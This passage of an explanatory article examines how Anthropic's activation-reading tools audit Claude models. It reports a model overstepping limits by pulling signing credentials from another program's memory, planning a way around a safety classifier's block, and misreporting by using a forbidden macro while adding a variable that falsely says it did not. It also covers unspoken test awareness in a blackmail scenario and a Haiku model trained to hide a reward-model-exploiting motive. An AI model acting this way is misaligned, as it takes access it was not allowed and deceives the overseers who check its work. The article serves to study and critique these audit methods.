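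The graph also supports only part of the conclusion, since it shows where 491 probably came from but not whether Opus recognized the answer as misleading. For evidence of recognition, Anthropic relies on the reader, on deception features that were active after the answer, and on an experiment in which Opus wrote the user's next message and produced messages such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Opus had the tool's output in its context when it wrote these messages. They show that it could notice the discrepancy, but it may not have done so while answering.

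### Knowledge that could belong to the reader

Another case from the same system card is harder to interpret. When a prompt used the unusual formatting of a 2024 study, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in that study. The final model did this much less often. But when Anthropic ran the reader on a harmless reply to such a prompt, the descriptions still mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024, the month the study appeared.

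Anthropic takes this as evidence that Opus still connects the prompt with the study, although its output doesn't mention the link. But the reader started as a copy of Opus, so it could have recognized the formatting and added the company's name itself.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, which makes the test less informative. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. When Anthropic suppressed one direction in Opus 4.6's activations that is associated with testing, misaligned behaviour rose moderately in automated audits, although blackmail and sabotage stayed near zero in more specific tests.

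Developers can count how often a model says it is being tested, but the model may recognize a test without saying so. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus didn't blackmail Kyle and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the auxiliary network reading its activations produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

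Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such descriptions to measure evaluation awareness. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the reader describe the activation at each one. A language model graded every description, and they counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation.

The hard part was separating references to a test from descriptions of the task. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as a reference to a test because SWE-bench is a well-known coding benchmark, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

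Since nobody can observe what Opus believes, the researchers changed how much each situation resembled a test and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

They first compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability, with real use. Of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They took this 4% as a rough noise level. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those, Opus never mentioned being in a test. Anthropic's summary gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified and 16% for a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% for conversations on claude.ai. With only 50 transcripts, the true Claude Code rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

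Next, they steered Opus with the difference between its activations on a prompt that mentions testing and on a matched prompt that doesn't. Steering towards testing raised measured awareness and steering away lowered it on all six evaluations in this experiment, even those where Opus never mentioned a test.

Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

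All three results would be expected if the reader detects a representation of testing in Opus, but each has another possible explanation. Benchmark prompts are worded differently from real requests, and the rewritten prompts are worded differently from the originals. A reader that recovered the wording from an activation could recognize the benchmark even if Opus did not represent being tested. Steering adds a vector related to testing directly to the activations, so it shows that the reader can detect that vector but not that this happens without steering. A transcript-only baseline on the text around each sampled token would show how well the wording alone predicts the reader's results.

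Some evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 recognizes more tests than it mentions. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model for three days, and Anthropic published the findings in the system card. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it identified the evaluation correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

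This method doesn't need activations, but it has two weaknesses that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute to follow-up questions in general. The question may lead the model to notice clues it had ignored during the task, and a deceptive model could lie in its answer.

### Why the rates are only relative

A rate of 20% doesn't mean that Opus believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The result depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers read. Suppose each description has a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 does so is

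1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

With 100 tokens it would be 45%, even though the target had not changed. The length of the response matters too, since 50 tokens cover a larger share of a short answer than of a long one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. The safest comparison is between two versions of the same evaluation with responses of similar length.

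On the blackmail test, the measure clearly missed some awareness. This was the only evaluation on which Opus mentioned being in a test in more than 5% of transcripts, yet the reader detected awareness in fewer transcripts than Opus mentioned it in. One reason is that the measure used only 50 random tokens per response. If Opus states its suspicion in 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, that sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it, so reading more tokens might not have solved the problem.

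In February, Anthropic had applied a similar 50-token measure to the same test and reported very high rates of unspoken awareness. Differences in the reader or the grader could explain the conflicting results. Either way, the absolute rates depend on details of the method.

### An audit with a known answer

The Opus audits have no known correct answers against which to check their conclusions. To measure how often a reader leads to the right conclusion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden motive.

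The motive concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Haiku first learned from made-up documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and hide this.

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated Haiku. It could always talk to the model, and in some conditions it could also use an NLA, look at sparse autoencoder features or search the training data. To succeed, its report had to establish that Haiku knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the behaviours. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports.

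| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Success rate of 12% to 15%, compared with under 3% |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit, because searching alone worked well |
| All training data | Higher success rate |

In a typical successful run, the agent got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions across the reply, and found one that labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found, but it helped the agent connect them to the motive. Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help in any condition. They revealed individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea of reward-model bias.

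Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fake study, did better than those that could search everything. Agents with full access tended to assume that misalignment comes from later training and to search the data from that stage instead.

The gain without training data is valuable because in a real audit the responsible documents may be very rare or may not exist. Anthropic had earlier found that agents with a sparse autoencoder could succeed at this task only if the autoencoder's training data included the fake documents. The NLA's training data didn't include them. Still, the agent with the NLA failed in at least 85% of runs, and some choices in the setup helped it.

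The result depended partly on the layer. The researchers trained this NLA just before the middle of Haiku, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up, the depth used for the main Claude autoencoders, often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor without the earlier work would probably have used the later layer and missed the motive.

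The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which they thought an earlier version undervalued. They then adjusted the rules to match their own grades on 22 reports and kept them fixed for all runs. The clause is reasonable because the experiment is about internal evidence, but it allows a description that labels a behaviour as reward-model bias to count as a success even if no other method confirms it.

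The reader also started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the fake documents before the NLA training began and could have mentioned the Oxford study without finding it in an activation. This matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because the reader got the knowledge from that same model. But it weakens the claim that Haiku was drawing on the study when it added the chocolate. The researchers could test whether the reader mentions the study unprompted by the activations by giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5.

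### Other audits in 2026

Anthropic called its reader an activation oracle in the Opus 4.6 system card, although the reader produced free-form descriptions instead of answering questions. Anthropic had renamed it an activation verbalizer by the time the Mythos Preview card appeared in April 2026.

In one case from that card, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the signing credentials, so it searched the system for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. The reader's output described a risky attempt to extract secrets, and a sparse autoencoder feature for security risks was also active. Anthropic concludes that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe, but finds no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

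In another case, the two tools gave different impressions. After a safety classifier blocked a dangerous permission setting, Mythos Preview planned a way around the block. Sparse autoencoder features for secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan, which suggests bad faith. The reader's descriptions at the time of the block presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model represented that it was getting around a check, but didn't represent this as wrong. An auditor with only the features might have judged the model more harshly.

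Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a third case, in which Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The reader's descriptions referred to a grader that the variable could mislead, but the model's own output did not. The reward-to-penalty experiment followed up on this idea, but it used Opus 4.6 in an artificial setting, so it can't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing.

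Researchers continued to use NLAs with Claude Opus 4.8, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of May 28. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the researchers used them during the model's training to find cases where it appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing also call NLAs common in pre-deployment audits, but both of their examples are Anthropic models. Mossing works at Anthropic, and Bazzani did the work as a fellow there.

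The reader-based findings about Opus and Mythos Preview, the rates of unspoken awareness and the results of the Haiku audit all come from Anthropic alone. The company trained the targets and the readers, and Claude models did much of the investigating and grading, so they could all share some errors. Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments without access to Claude's activations. They can test the released autoencoders on open models, as Torrielli and colleagues did, or study Claude's behaviour, as the UK AI Security Institute did.
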